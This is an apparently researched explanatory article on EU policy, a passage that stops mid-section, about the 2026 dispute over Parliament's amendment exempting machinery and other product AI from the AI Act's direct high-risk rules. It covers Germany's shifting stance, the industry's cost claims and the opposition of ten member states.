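# The April 2026 paper by ten EU states against exempting industrial AI from the AI Act

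## What would the exemption have changed in the AI Act?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, though most of its duties start later and in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI to make the law simpler to apply. The European Parliament then added an exemption that the Commission had not requested. The Act's strictest rules would no longer apply directly to AI inside machinery, medical devices, toys, lifts and a range of other products, and the older safety laws for each kind of product would govern it instead. Germany backed an exemption like this. In April 2026 the news outlet Politico reported on a document in which ten member states, including Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia,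 Slovenia and Spain, opposed it as deregulation rather than simplification. The final law, in July 2026, exempted machinery from the direct rules but kept the category of directly regulated products.

Formally, the exemption would only move entries from one list in an annex to another. The effect of this move depends on how the Act identifies the AI it regulates most heavily.

### How a product's AI becomes high-risk

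The Act grades AI by risk. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels, from practices that the law bans outright, such as social scoring, down to systems with minimal or no risk. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the level just below the bans, only if the systems meet the Act's heaviest requirements. Some AI is high-risk because of how people use it. Annex III of the Act covers, for example, software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. AI in products can qualify as high-risk under a separate provision, Article 6(1).

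Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions, which the European Parliament's committee report on the Omnibus (2026) reprints as they stood that spring. First, the AI must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that same law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body, and not only the maker, checks the product before it goes on sale. The conditions apply even if the AI is sold separately, so a software update or an add-on can also be high-risk.

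Most of the argument about scope concerns the term "safety component". Article 3(14), as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archive copy of the law before its amendment, defines this as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May 2026, a component meets the first condition if the provider designed it to prevent or reduce a danger, while the second condition depends only on the consequences of failure. The guidelines give the example of AI that tunes the flame in a household gas appliance to save fuel. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the software is still a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. AI that only learns when the household likes its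 heating on is not a safety component, because its failure would at worst leave the rooms cold or raise the bill.

The requirement of an outside check narrows the group further. The makers of many products under the Annex I laws may declare conformity themselves, and AI in those products does not become high-risk by this route. The European Commission expects many consumer systems, including smart home appliances, to fail at least one of the conditions. The exemption therefore concerned only industrial AI that affects safety, in products that the EU already considered risky enough for independent inspection.

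### Section A and Section B

Annex I has two sections. Section A contains laws on twelve kinds of product:

- machinery
- toys
- recreational craft and personal watercraft
- lifts
- equipment for potentially explosive atmospheres
- radio equipment
- pressure equipment
- cableway installations
- personal protective equipment
- appliances burning gaseous fuels
- medical devices
- in vitro diagnostic medical devices, such as blood tests

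These laws follow a common EU template, the New Legislative Framework. Each law sets essential requirements in general terms, technical standards supply the detail, and the maker puts a CE mark on the product to show that it complies.

The eight laws in Section B are mostly about transport. They cover civil aviation (with separate laws for security and safety), cars and lorries, motorcycles, tractors, ships' equipment and railways. In these sectors, public authorities typically check a type of vehicle or aircraft against very detailed technical rules and approve it before anyone may sell it.

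For a high-risk system in a Section A product, the AI Act's duties apply directly to the company that sells it, which the Act calls the provider. The main ones are these:

- Risk management (Article 9): the provider identifies the dangers, reduces them, tests the result and keeps doing so over the system's lifetime.
- Data governance (Article 10): training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider looks for bias in them.
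- Technical documentation (Article 11): a file, ready before sale, from which an authority can judge compliance.
- Logging (Article 12): the system automatically records events while it runs.
- Instructions (Article 13): the customer learns how accurate the system is and under what conditions it may fail.
- Human oversight (Article 14): a person can follow what the system is doing, overrule it and stop it.
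- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15): the system performs consistently and withstands errors and attacks.
- Quality management (Article 17): the company has written procedures for design, testing, data and the handling of incidents.
- Monitoring after sale (Article 72): the provider collects evidence of how the system performs in use.
- Incident reporting (Article 73): the provider tells the authorities of a serious incident within 15 days at the latest, or ten if someone has died.

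Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the AI system itself, while the remaining duties cover how the company must behave before and after the sale. Parliament's amendment treated the two groups differently. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 2(2) removes nearly all of this for Section B products. Under the Act as it stood in April 2026, only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 applied to them. Article 6(1) is the classification rule, so the AI still counts as high-risk. Articles 102 to 109 each amend one of the eight Section B laws, requiring the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account whenever it writes detailed rules on AI safety components under that law. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act periodically. Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised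 schemes for trying out new AI), applies only once the requirements for high-risk systems have become part of the sectoral law.

These provisions classify AI in a Section B product as high-risk but place no direct obligations on the manufacturer. They leave the Commission to set the requirements later, sector by sector. Until it does, the manufacturer only has to comply with the existing sectoral law.

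### A camera that stops a press

For example, the maker of a metalworking press that operators load by hand might mount a camera above the opening and use an image-recognition model to cut the drive when it detects a hand. Stopping the press for a stray glove would lose the factory a few seconds, but failing to detect a hand may lead to an amputation.

The camera system is clearly a safety component, and the Commission's draft guidelines list AI that triggers a "safe stop" in dangerous conditions as an example of a safety function. The EU's new machinery law, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from January 2027 and requires an outside check for safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. It is debatable whether a model that stays fixed after sale counts as self-evolving, but this example assumes that the law covers this one.

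With machinery in Section A, the press maker is the provider under the AI Act if it sells the camera system with the press under its own name, even if it bought the system from a supplier. It has to consider what happens when oil clouds the lens or the light over the workbench fails. Its training images must resemble the workshops where the press will stand, so images of bare, pale, well-lit hands are not enough for a factory whose workers have different skin tones and wear dark gloves. The press maker must state in the instructions how often the system misses a hand, and a person at the factory must be able to intervene. The system also keeps a log, which helps investigators determine after an accident whether the system missed the hand or detected it but the brake failed.

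Under Article 43(3), the maker follows the procedure in the machinery law, and that assessment also covers the AI requirements, so there is no second inspection. The maker continues to collect data after the sale. If the camera misses a hand and the operator suffers serious harm, the accident is a "serious incident" under the Act, and the maker has to report it.

Factories that use high-risk AI have duties under the Act, as well as manufacturers. Article 26 requires a business using such a system to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people and, if it is an employer, tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the system.

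If the machinery law had been moved to Section B and the rest of the Act had stayed as it stood in April 2026, the camera would have remained high-risk in name. But the maker would no longer have had to meet Articles 9 to 15, run the AI Act's quality management system, or monitor and report under Articles 72 and 73. The employer's duties under Article 26 would also have disappeared. Machinery law would still have required the maker to assess the hazards and build a safe machine, and an outside body would still have examined the safety component. One of the main points in dispute was how much of what the AI Act no longer required would have been covered by machinery law alone.

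Articles 102 to 109 amend the eight existing Section B laws by name, instructing the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account. Machinery law is not among the eight, so this bare version of the transfer, with no matching article, would also have left machinery without even that instruction, unlike cars and aircraft. Parliament evidently saw the problem, judging by its amendments, but these make sense only in light of the procedure that produced them.

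### Who decides, and why August mattered

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the 27 member states' governments, then amend the proposal and must both adopt the same text. In the Council, a text needs the votes of at least 15 states that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more states with over 35% of the population can block it.

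Most of the Council's work happens below the level of ministers. National ambassadors agree a negotiating mandate in the Permanent Representatives Committee. The Presidency, which rotates between states every six months and was held by Cyprus in the first half of 2026, takes that mandate into trilogues, where Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate the final wording. The Presidency has to go back to the ambassadors if it wants to concede something outside its mandate. A group of governments can influence the negotiations at this stage by using a paper to tell the Presidency which concessions it could not get the Council to accept.

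The Omnibus moved quickly after the Commission presented it on 19 November 2025. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) reports that national delegations were pressing for swift agreement by 25 February 2026. On 13 March, the ambassadors settled the Council's mandate. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which compares the Council's and Parliament's positions, notes that this mandate did not address the transfer. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* records that Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties adopted their text on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions.

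The full Parliament followed with 569 votes in favour, 45 against and 23 abstentions. The Council's note dates the vote to 25 March, but it was surely on Thursday 26 March, the date given in the European Parliament's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The final text adopted in June (European Parliament, 2026) also dates the amendments to 26 March. The first trilogue took place on 26 March too, and MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026) reported that the plenary had largely confirmed the committees' version.

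Lawmakers were in a hurry because the AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, and so were some of the national authorities that would supervise them. The Omnibus would postpone these duties, and by March Parliament and Council agreed on the new date of 2 December 2027. But the postponement had to become law before the original deadline to take effect in time. A&O Shearman outlined a timetable with a political deal on 28 April, formal votes in May and June and publication in July, and advised its clients to keep preparing for August.

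The duties for AI in products such as presses and pacemakers were due to start on 2 August 2027, a year after those for Annex III, and both institutions wanted to postpone them to 2 August 2028. Nothing about these products therefore had to be settled by the summer of 2026. But the transfer was in the same bill as the postponement that everybody wanted, and a deadlock over the transfer could have let the duties for Annex III systems such as recruitment software start on time, without standards in place. This gave some leverage to anyone on either side who was prepared to hold out, and it left little time to study a change that would affect twelve sectors.

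### What Parliament voted for

The European Parliament's official summary of the vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, says that obligations under the AI Act "can be less stringent" for products that sectoral laws already regulate. The amendments go considerably further than that phrase suggests.

Parliament's amendments would have deleted Section A of Annex I and moved its contents to Section B as points 20a to 20m. These thirteen points cover twelve kinds of product, because machinery appears under both the 2006 directive and the regulation that replaces it. A rewritten Article 2(2) would have applied only a short list of the Act's provisions to every product under Annex I, so Article 6(1) would no longer have subjected any product to the full set of high-risk duties. Parliament argued in a new recital that the AI Act and product legislation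 overlap and burden companies without adding protection.

Parliament also inserted twelve new articles, 110a to 110l, one for each kind of product. Without them, the text would have given all twelve kinds the bare exemption described in the press example. Each article amends the sectoral law so that, for high-risk AI, the "relevant requirements" of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "shall be deemed to constitute essential health and safety requirements". The press maker would still have had to deal with training data, logs and human oversight, but under machinery law. Each article also lets the Commission adapt the sectoral requirements, but the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account and, for high-risk AI, may not go beyond them.

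The Presidency still read the result as an exemption, warning in its 17 April note to the ambassadors that the sectors in question "would be largely exempted" from the Act's high-risk rules for some time. That overstates the effect of the text Parliament adopted, because the clause in the twelve new articles does not depend on the Commission acting first. The warning would have been accurate for a transfer without those articles. Even so, the Presidency had better grounds for it than a quick reading of Parliament's text suggests.

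The clause carries over only the requirements on the AI system. The AI Act's rules on quality management, employers' duties, monitoring and incident reporting would no longer have applied, unless the sectoral law contained something similar. The amendments also do not define which requirements are "relevant", and a manufacturer and an inspector could easily disagree about whether the rules on bias in training data are relevant to an industrial press. Five of the sectoral laws that Parliament amended, those on recreational craft, lifts, explosive atmospheres, radio equipment and pressure equipment, are directives, which bind companies only through national legislation. In those sectors, all 27 member states would ordinarily have had to write the new requirements into national law before they applied to companies there. The Commission may not exceed the AI Act's requirements, but when it adapts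 the rules for a sector it only has to take them into account, which leaves room for weaker rules.

Parliament also narrowed the high-risk class. Under its version of Article 6(1), an AI safety component would count as high-risk only if its functioning is "necessary to ensure" that the product meets EU safety requirements. Suppose the press also has a conventional light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when something breaks them, and that the curtain alone satisfies the law. The camera is then an extra layer of protection and arguably not necessary in this sense. If so, it would not count as high-risk, and the requirements that Articles 110a to 110l were supposed to preserve would not apply to it, even though operators might well come to rely on it.

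On 1 April, six days after the plenary vote, the Presidency met national officials to ask for their views. Based on that meeting and later written comments, it concluded that the Council would not support "such a radical change in the regulatory architecture of the AI Act". The question went on the agenda of the second trilogue, scheduled for 28 April.

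## Why did Germany, industry and the Parliament want it?

Germany, the EU's most populous state, was the most important government on Parliament's side. It is hard to establish how much of Parliament's amendment Germany supported, because its position changed several times in six months, and the chancellor, the digital ministry and the lobbyists who dealt with them all described it differently.

### Germany's position, October 2025 to April 2026

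The German government sent its requests to Brussels on 23 October 2025, four weeks before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, the main request on AI was a one-year delay for high-risk systems, which the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had suggested some months earlier. The government also wanted to delete the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment and to align terms that the AI Act and machinery law define differently. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* that a draft of the government's paper would also have let existing inspection bodies assess compliance with the AI Act. None of these requests would have moved a product out of Section A.

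When the Presidency collected written comments in late February 2026, German officials called their views preliminary and still referred their colleagues to the October paper, as well as to further comments from January, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

By early April Germany had also proposed an equivalence clause, under which sectoral law would take precedence where it overlaps with the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE, in its *Q&A* (2026) defending the transfer, cited this proposal as a sign that Berlin shared its concerns, "even if it takes a different legislative form". DIGITALEUROPE is the Brussels trade association for digital industries, and it led the campaign for the transfer. It had every reason to count Germany as a supporter of the transfer itself, and on 9 April it did not do so. (An equivalence clause would not have ended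 the dispute either: Denmark, Slovenia and Spain, in *Simplification Without Deregulation*, rejected a broad version of it along with the transfer.)

Chancellor Friedrich Merz went further on 19 April, at the opening of the Hannover Messe, the world's largest industrial trade fair. He promised to ease the EU's AI rules and, "where possible, to exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket" (translated in Rinke and Burger, 2026, *Germany's Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*). heise online's *Chancellor Merz* reported his reasons: the Act's drafters could not have foreseen how widely industry would use AI, and AI would raise productivity and cut costs. These are reasons for looser rules whether or not any rule in the AI Act duplicates another.

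Two days later the digital ministry gave a more careful account to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, which had asked in December for a review of the EU's AI rules. In this reply the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026) said it wanted to avoid double regulation and let companies prove conformity through the procedures they already use under sectoral law. It promised not to lower the AI Act's level of protection. The reply does not mention Section B.

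Others understood Berlin to want more than this. MLex's *EU countries maintain diverging views on AI Act interplay with sectoral laws* put Germany and Italy among the backers of Parliament's proposal. BVDW and eco's *Jetzt handeln, um KI-Anwendung in Deutschland zu stärken!* (2026), a letter the two German internet industry associations sent to Merz and Wildberger on 23 April, referred in passing to the merger of Sections A and B as something both men supported. The associations are unlikely to have invented this in a letter to the ministers themselves, though lobbyists' letters are not the best evidence of what ministers think.

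A week later, Germany's position was narrower. Markus Richter, state secretary at the digital ministry, told a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Cyprus on 30 April that Germany recommended moving only "industrial regulation" and leaving the rest in Section A, according to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* (2026). Richter did not define the term. It must include machinery and presumably excludes toys and blood tests, but it is unclear whether it includes radio equipment.

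Germany probably did back the full transfer for part of April, at least in conversation, but the evidence for this is other people's accounts. Richter put a partial transfer on record. By the end of the month, Parliament wanted to move twelve kinds of product, while Germany favoured moving an unspecified few.

### What a machine builder would do twice

The German government and industry both complained of double regulation. *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), a paper by the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, says that manufacturers must carry out two separate conformity assessments for one product, although their contents overlap. DIGITALEUROPE wrote that for industrial robots and medical devices, the two procedures "are legally distinct and cannot be merged into one".

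As a description of the law, this is wrong. The maker of the press with the hand-detecting camera does face two sets of requirements, but the Act let it combine most of the procedure:

| Task | Under machinery law | Under the AI Act | What the maker could combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An outside body examines the safety component | The camera must meet Articles 9 to 15 | One inspection, under the machinery procedure, covers both (Article 43(3)) |
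| Technical file | Required | Required | One file (Article 11(2)) |
| Risk assessment | Hazards of the whole machine | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | One process may cover both (Article 9(10)) |
| Declaration of conformity | Required | Required | One declaration (Article 47(3)) |
| Quality system | Only if the maker chooses an inspection route based on one | Required | The maker may build the AI duties into a system that sectoral law requires (Article 17(3)) |
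| Monitoring after sale | More limited duties, such as investigating complaints | A monitoring plan | The maker may use an existing monitoring plan, if sectoral law requires one (Article 72(4)) |

The press maker would have the most new work in the last two rows, and most of that work is not duplication. If machinery law does not require a full quality system or a monitoring plan, the AI Act adds one. A manufacturer may reasonably object to the addition, but the duty would cost just as much under another law, so the manufacturer would save money only if the duty were dropped.

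DIGITALEUROPE wrote that nobody can merge the two assessments. Three pages later, it described the combined procedure in Article 43(3), which does merge them, and argued that it fails in practice. ZVEI made the same argument more briefly. This is the better argument for the exemption, and it has three parts.

First, a joint inspection does not remove the overlap between the two laws' requirements. The AI Act's requirements apply in full in the machinery assessment, even where machinery law already has rules on the same subject, as it does for risk assessment and the reliability of control systems. The definitions also differ. Suppose the press maker sends its customers a software update that makes the camera better at recognising gloved hands. It has to decide under each law's own test whether the update is a "substantial modification", which can trigger a new assessment, and the two answers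 may differ. This is a nuisance, though lawmakers could also fix it by aligning the definitions, as Germany had asked them to do in October.

Another reason was a shortage of qualified inspectors. A body that inspects machinery may check the AI requirements only after an authority has confirmed that it meets some of the AI Act's own rules for such bodies. Most had not yet received that confirmation. DIGITALEUROPE cited a figure for medical devices, where the inspection bodies' association found that only about 20 of 44 bodies planned to apply. A manufacturer whose usual inspector is not qualified would have to hire a second one, if it could find one, and its product would then go through two separate assessments. The postponement to August 2028 gave the authorities more time to qualify inspectors. DIGITALEUROPE argued that a delay would only defer the problem, which is fair if the authorities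 do not use the extra time to qualify more of them.

Some sectoral laws let a manufacturer skip the outside inspection if it follows all the relevant harmonised standards, which are European technical standards whose users are presumed to comply with the law. Under Article 43(3), a maker of high-risk AI can keep this option only by also following harmonised standards for the AI requirements, and these did not yet exist. Companies that used to certify their own products would therefore have to pay an inspector. This would not affect the press maker, because machinery law already requires an outside check of its camera. The argument is stronger for products such as radio equipment, which manufacturers often certify themselves.

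DIGITALEUROPE also pointed out that the testing companies, which were among the most vocal opponents of the transfer, would earn money from these extra inspections. The manufacturers' arguments deserve the same scepticism, because they would have to pay for the inspections.

Together, the three points justify some change to the law, but not obviously the transfer, since clearer definitions, faster approval of inspectors and a delay until the standards are ready would deal with most of them. Industry replied that smaller fixes had already failed, and that the Commission itself had accepted the reasoning for the transfer in December 2025, when it proposed moving medical devices to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) argued in February that the same reasoning should extend to machinery and radio equipment.

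### Where the €600,000 came from

The industry's preferred figure for the initial cost of compliance for a small company with a high-risk AI product was €600,000. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), an open letter of 12 March to Parliament and the Council, gave it alongside figures from the Commission's analysis of up to €319,000 at the start and up to €150,000 in each later year.

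The letter cites a March 2025 study, *European AI Standards*, for the higher figure. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI. These had between five and 4,000 employees and worked in fields from insurance to defence. The interviews produced a handful of cost estimates. AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, and expected compliance to take up 10–20% of their managers' time. One medical technology company thought certification would cost over €200,000. Some legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000. Kilian and colleagues give a range of €100,000 to €300,000 a year in their summary.

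The €600,000 total is the sum of three amounts that DIGITALEUROPE's director general lists in a reference note to the article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026): €300,000 for annual operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. But these are estimates by different companies in different businesses, and the €300,000, a legal technology firm's annual compliance cost, very likely already includes its compliance staff. None of the amounts comes from a machine builder. The previous day's joint letter gave the same total but included management time and left out the €300,000.

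The meaning of the number also changed. In March it was the cost of complying with the AI Act. In its April Q&A, DIGITALEUROPE said it was based on "Commission methodology". After negotiators reached a deal in May, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the end of up to €600,000 in "duplicative" first-year costs for a typical small or medium-sized company, again citing Kilian and colleagues. But the people Kilian and colleagues interviewed were estimating the total cost of the AI Act to them, and nobody had worked out how much of that cost came from repeating what sectoral law already required.

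The researchers had interests of their own. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Ebel also worked for CertifAI, and Jäck for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm. Testing companies profit from mandatory checks, while investors in start-ups would generally prefer fewer of them. In any case, the researchers do not recommend the transfer. Apart from later deadlines, they recommend nothing that would require amending the AI Act, and they acknowledge that the costs "might seem reasonable for high-risk AI system providers".

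ZVEI's paper cites a much lower Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional costs per product for companies that can reuse existing systems, such as their risk management. ZVEI considered this optimistic, and the true cost may well be higher. But the lower range is the relevant one for the double-regulation argument, because that argument applies only to manufacturers that already have these systems. A company that has to build everything from nothing may face a bill of €319,000, but it would not be duplicating existing work.

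However, ZVEI had a good point about volume. Industrial AI typically sells in far smaller numbers than consumer products, so a fixed cost is higher per unit. If the press maker sells 50 presses with the camera, €40,400 comes to about €800 per press. For a toy maker selling 50,000 toys, the same sum would come to about €0.80 per toy.

DIGITALEUROPE's estimate for the whole economy, €31 billion over five years, should also be treated with caution. The association said it covered 2.2 million European manufacturers. On its own figures, a company that pays €600,000 in the first year and €150,000 in each of the next four spends €1.2 million in total. At that rate, €31 billion would cover the costs of about 26,000 companies, or just over 1% of the 2.2 million. Bonefeld-Dahl's article also includes an estimate of €3.3 billion a year for complying with the AI Act, which over five years adds up to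 roughly half of the €31 billion.

The article also gives an example that is more persuasive than the totals. At one manufacturer, animals wandering through the safety light barriers at night were shutting down production. The company developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. The requirements it listed included longer technical documentation, a data protection impact assessment, evidence on bias, penetration testing and monitoring after sale.

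Industry feared losing this kind of useful, unglamorous AI. But the system keeps a dangerous machine running when it classifies whatever has crossed the barrier as something other than a person, so it should be tested thoroughly. Parliament's version of the transfer would probably not have saved the project. The data protection assessment comes from a separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Documentation, bias and cybersecurity fall under the articles that Parliament intended to carry over into machinery law. Of the items on the list, only the monitoring would clearly have been dropped.

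### The industry campaign

In July 2025, ZVEI (2025) called for cutting the AI Act back to essentials and removing from its scope the products that EU product law already covers. In *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, the BDI, the federation of German industries, asked the Commission to switch to sector-specific rules for industrial AI by "excluding Annex I". Large companies also pressed for change, and Siemens chief executive Roland Busch was among those who wanted radical reform.

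By spring 2026 the industry associations had softened their language. ZVEI now wrote that it wanted a single assessment procedure and that the Act's requirements would not be weaker. DIGITALEUROPE called its demand "procedural, not substantive". The associations may have changed their minds, or they may have noticed that "simplification" would win more support in Brussels than an exemption. The change helps explain why opponents distrusted the softer version. It would be unfair, though, to judge Parliament's text by the demands of 2025, since it carried over much of what ZVEI and the BDI had wanted to remove.

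According to DIGITALEUROPE, 48 associations backed the March letter, from sectors including machinery, medical devices, electronics, agriculture and cars. They asked for all sectors under product safety law to move from Section A to Section B. They also asked for the AI Act's deadlines to be postponed in a separate, faster bill, which would have removed the time pressure from the debate over the move.

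The VDMA, which represents German machine builders, had the most direct stake. Its deputy executive director, Hartmut Rauen, welcomed Merz's call for relief and described Parliament's initiative as a step in the right direction. In a comment on the trilogue, the VDMA said lawmakers could simplify the rules for industrial AI without opening gaps, because EU law already strictly regulates machine safety, including the use of AI. The BDI objected that the EU too often treated industrial AI like a consumer application. Some in industry would accept less than the full transfer, as long as it covered machinery.

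### The majority in Parliament, and the German coalition

In Parliament, the push came from the centre and the right. According to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*, the European People's Party, the largest group, wanted a lighter regime for all industrial sectors, and the liberal group Renew wanted broad exemptions for industrial and business-to-business AI. The European Conservatives and Reformers, further to the right, also sought reductions. Parliament's two lead negotiators were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European People's Party, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew.

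Their official reason, given in Parliament's new recital, was that overlapping laws burden companies without adding protection. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Produktgesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026), written for a venture of the German testing companies, attributes to Parliament the bolder assumption that existing sectoral laws are already sufficient. That is not quite fair, since Parliament would then have had no reason to write twelve articles importing the AI Act's requirements into those laws. Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) reported that in mid-April the negotiators set out their arguments in an unofficial paper and dismissed the Council's latest offer as too small a compromise.

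DIGITALEUROPE called the support in Parliament "strong and cross-party". The vote of 569 to 45 is a poor measure of support for the transfer, because members were voting on the whole package, including the postponement that nearly everyone wanted. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped to negotiate the original AI Act, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, were among those who disagreed with the transfer.

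Merz's own government was also divided. His Christian Democrats govern with the Social Democrats (SPD), whose members of the German parliament wrote to German MEPs urging them to oppose changes that would weaken the Act's framework. CADE Project's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*, which summarises a report by the news outlet Euractiv, describes their concern that exemptions for particular sectors could create inconsistencies and reduce protection, above all for consumers. The German Trade Union Confederation had already written to the federal labour minister on 23 March, three days before the plenary vote. It was concerned that workers who share their workspace with machines would lose the AI Act's protections.

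Richter's proposal of 30 April would have partly met the first of these objections, because toys and other consumer goods could have stayed in Section A. It did nothing for the unions, because Germany most wanted to move the machines their members work beside out of Section A.

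## What was the ten states' document, and who stood behind it?

Ten governments, by Politico's count, put their objections to the transfer in writing in the first half of April 2026, between Parliament's vote and the second trilogue. Politico's report is the main evidence for the document, because the text does not appear to be public. Council papers and other press reports are enough for a fair guess at the document's date and type, but not for a full list of the ten states.

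### A joint paper or a set of comments?

The document reportedly dates from 15 April, but that date has no independent confirmation and may come from confusion with another document. Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* mentions a "four-column" negotiating document of 15 April. Negotiators use such tables in trilogues to compare the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions of a text, with the compromise in the last column. This one mostly recorded technical points on which Parliament and Council already agreed, so it cannot be the document Politico described.

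Still, mid-April is about right. The Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026) put Parliament's position before national officials on 1 April, and the Presidency's note of 17 April drew on the written comments that followed. The comments must date from the 16 days in between.

Agence Europe also saw a "working document" in which several countries strongly opposed merging Sections A and B, according to its article *EU27 define their ‘red lines’ for negotiations with European Parliament*. The article appeared between about 18 and 21 April, judging by the number of the daily bulletin it ran in. This may well be the document that Politico saw, but the date and the countries are too uncertain to prove it.

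The term "working document" is a clue to the document's type, because the Council's secretariat uses it for compilations of national comments, among other things. In one such document, circulated on 5 March, the Council put remarks from 21 states into a table of more than 160 pages, arranged by article. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* uses the term in the same way, for a document of 11 February with 226 pages of comments and amendments from national delegations.

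The timing is also consistent with the document being a compilation. After a meeting on 30 January, the secretariat took 11 days to produce the Council of the EU's *Compiled comments from Austria and other Member States* (2026). The next round took 15 days, from the Presidency's request on 18 February to the table dated 5 March. A compilation dated 15 April would have come 14 days after the April meeting, with Easter in between.

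*EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 23 April that European governments had set out "their respective positions", which also sounds more like separate statements than a common one. The ten-state document was probably a compilation of comments in which a journalist counted ten opponents. It could still have been a joint paper, since three of the states wrote one in the same dispute.

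A joint paper would be stronger evidence of united opposition than a compilation of separate comments. Governments that sign a joint paper have agreed on its wording, and any that later gives way has to abandon a public commitment. If each government sent in its own comments, their reasons may differ, and some may object only mildly. The total also depends on how the reader classifies a state that has "serious concerns" but is open to compromise. If the document was a compilation, no state endorsed all of it, and the ten had in common only that they disliked the same amendment.

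### The paper by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain

The fullest statement of the case against the transfer is in a different document, the non-paper *Simplification Without Deregulation*, which only Denmark, Slovenia and Spain signed. A non-paper is an informal note that governments circulate to promote a position without making it an official proposal. This one consists of a short argument and an annex that compares the AI Act with machinery law. It has no date, and the news outlet Table.Media hosts a copy.

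The three governments must have written their document no earlier than 13 March, because they call on the Presidency to "uphold the Council's mandate", which did not exist until then. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also gives that date for the mandate. They treat the transfer as still only a proposal, so they must have written before negotiators reached a deal in May. They most likely wrote after Parliament's committees voted for the transfer on 18 March. It is hard to be more exact, because the idea was circulating in the Council before Parliament took it up. In February, Finland told the other governments that Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, had proposed moving all of Section A to Section B.

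Spain probably drafted at least the annex. It contains stray Spanish, such as "Anexo IX" for "Annex IX" and "y" for "and", which the other two governments are unlikely to have introduced.

The non-paper was a reply to Germany as much as to Parliament. Besides the transfer, it rejects a broad equivalence clause based on "the same objectives", which Germany had proposed in nearly those words in February. Germany had also proposed treating manufacturers who follow the assessment procedure in Annex IX of the machinery regulation as having met most of the AI Act's requirements for a quality management system. The annex to the non-paper disputes this in a table of nine points. The non-paper's passing reference to DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, also has a counterpart in the German comments.

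The match is imperfect, because three of the nine points in the annex concern risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Germany's draft for machinery excluded these three parts of the quality system, so the AI Act's rules on them would still have applied in full. The three governments may have overstated what Germany wanted, or they may have been answering a later, broader German text or Germany's general equivalence clause, which had no such exceptions.

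The relationship between the non-paper and the ten-state document is uncertain. All three signatories are among the six states whose opposition is well established, and both documents criticise the transfer as deregulation rather than simplification. But the shared slogan is weak evidence of a shared text, because Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, also used it in Cyprus on 30 April, saying that "Spain is in favour of simplification, but not deregulation", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament*.

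The number of signatures is more informative. If ten governments had already agreed on a joint paper, three of them would have had little reason to circulate another with weaker backing. The three states' non-paper may therefore have come first, with the others taking up its position later, or the ten may never have had a joint paper. The three may also have written theirs in late April to set out at length what they only had room to mention in their comments. None of these possibilities gives good reason to attribute the wording to the Netherlands or Austria, let alone to states whose names are in doubt.

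### Which ten states?

Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain were certainly among the ten states behind the paper. In early May, Agence Europe named all six, along with Hungary, as opponents of Parliament's amendment.

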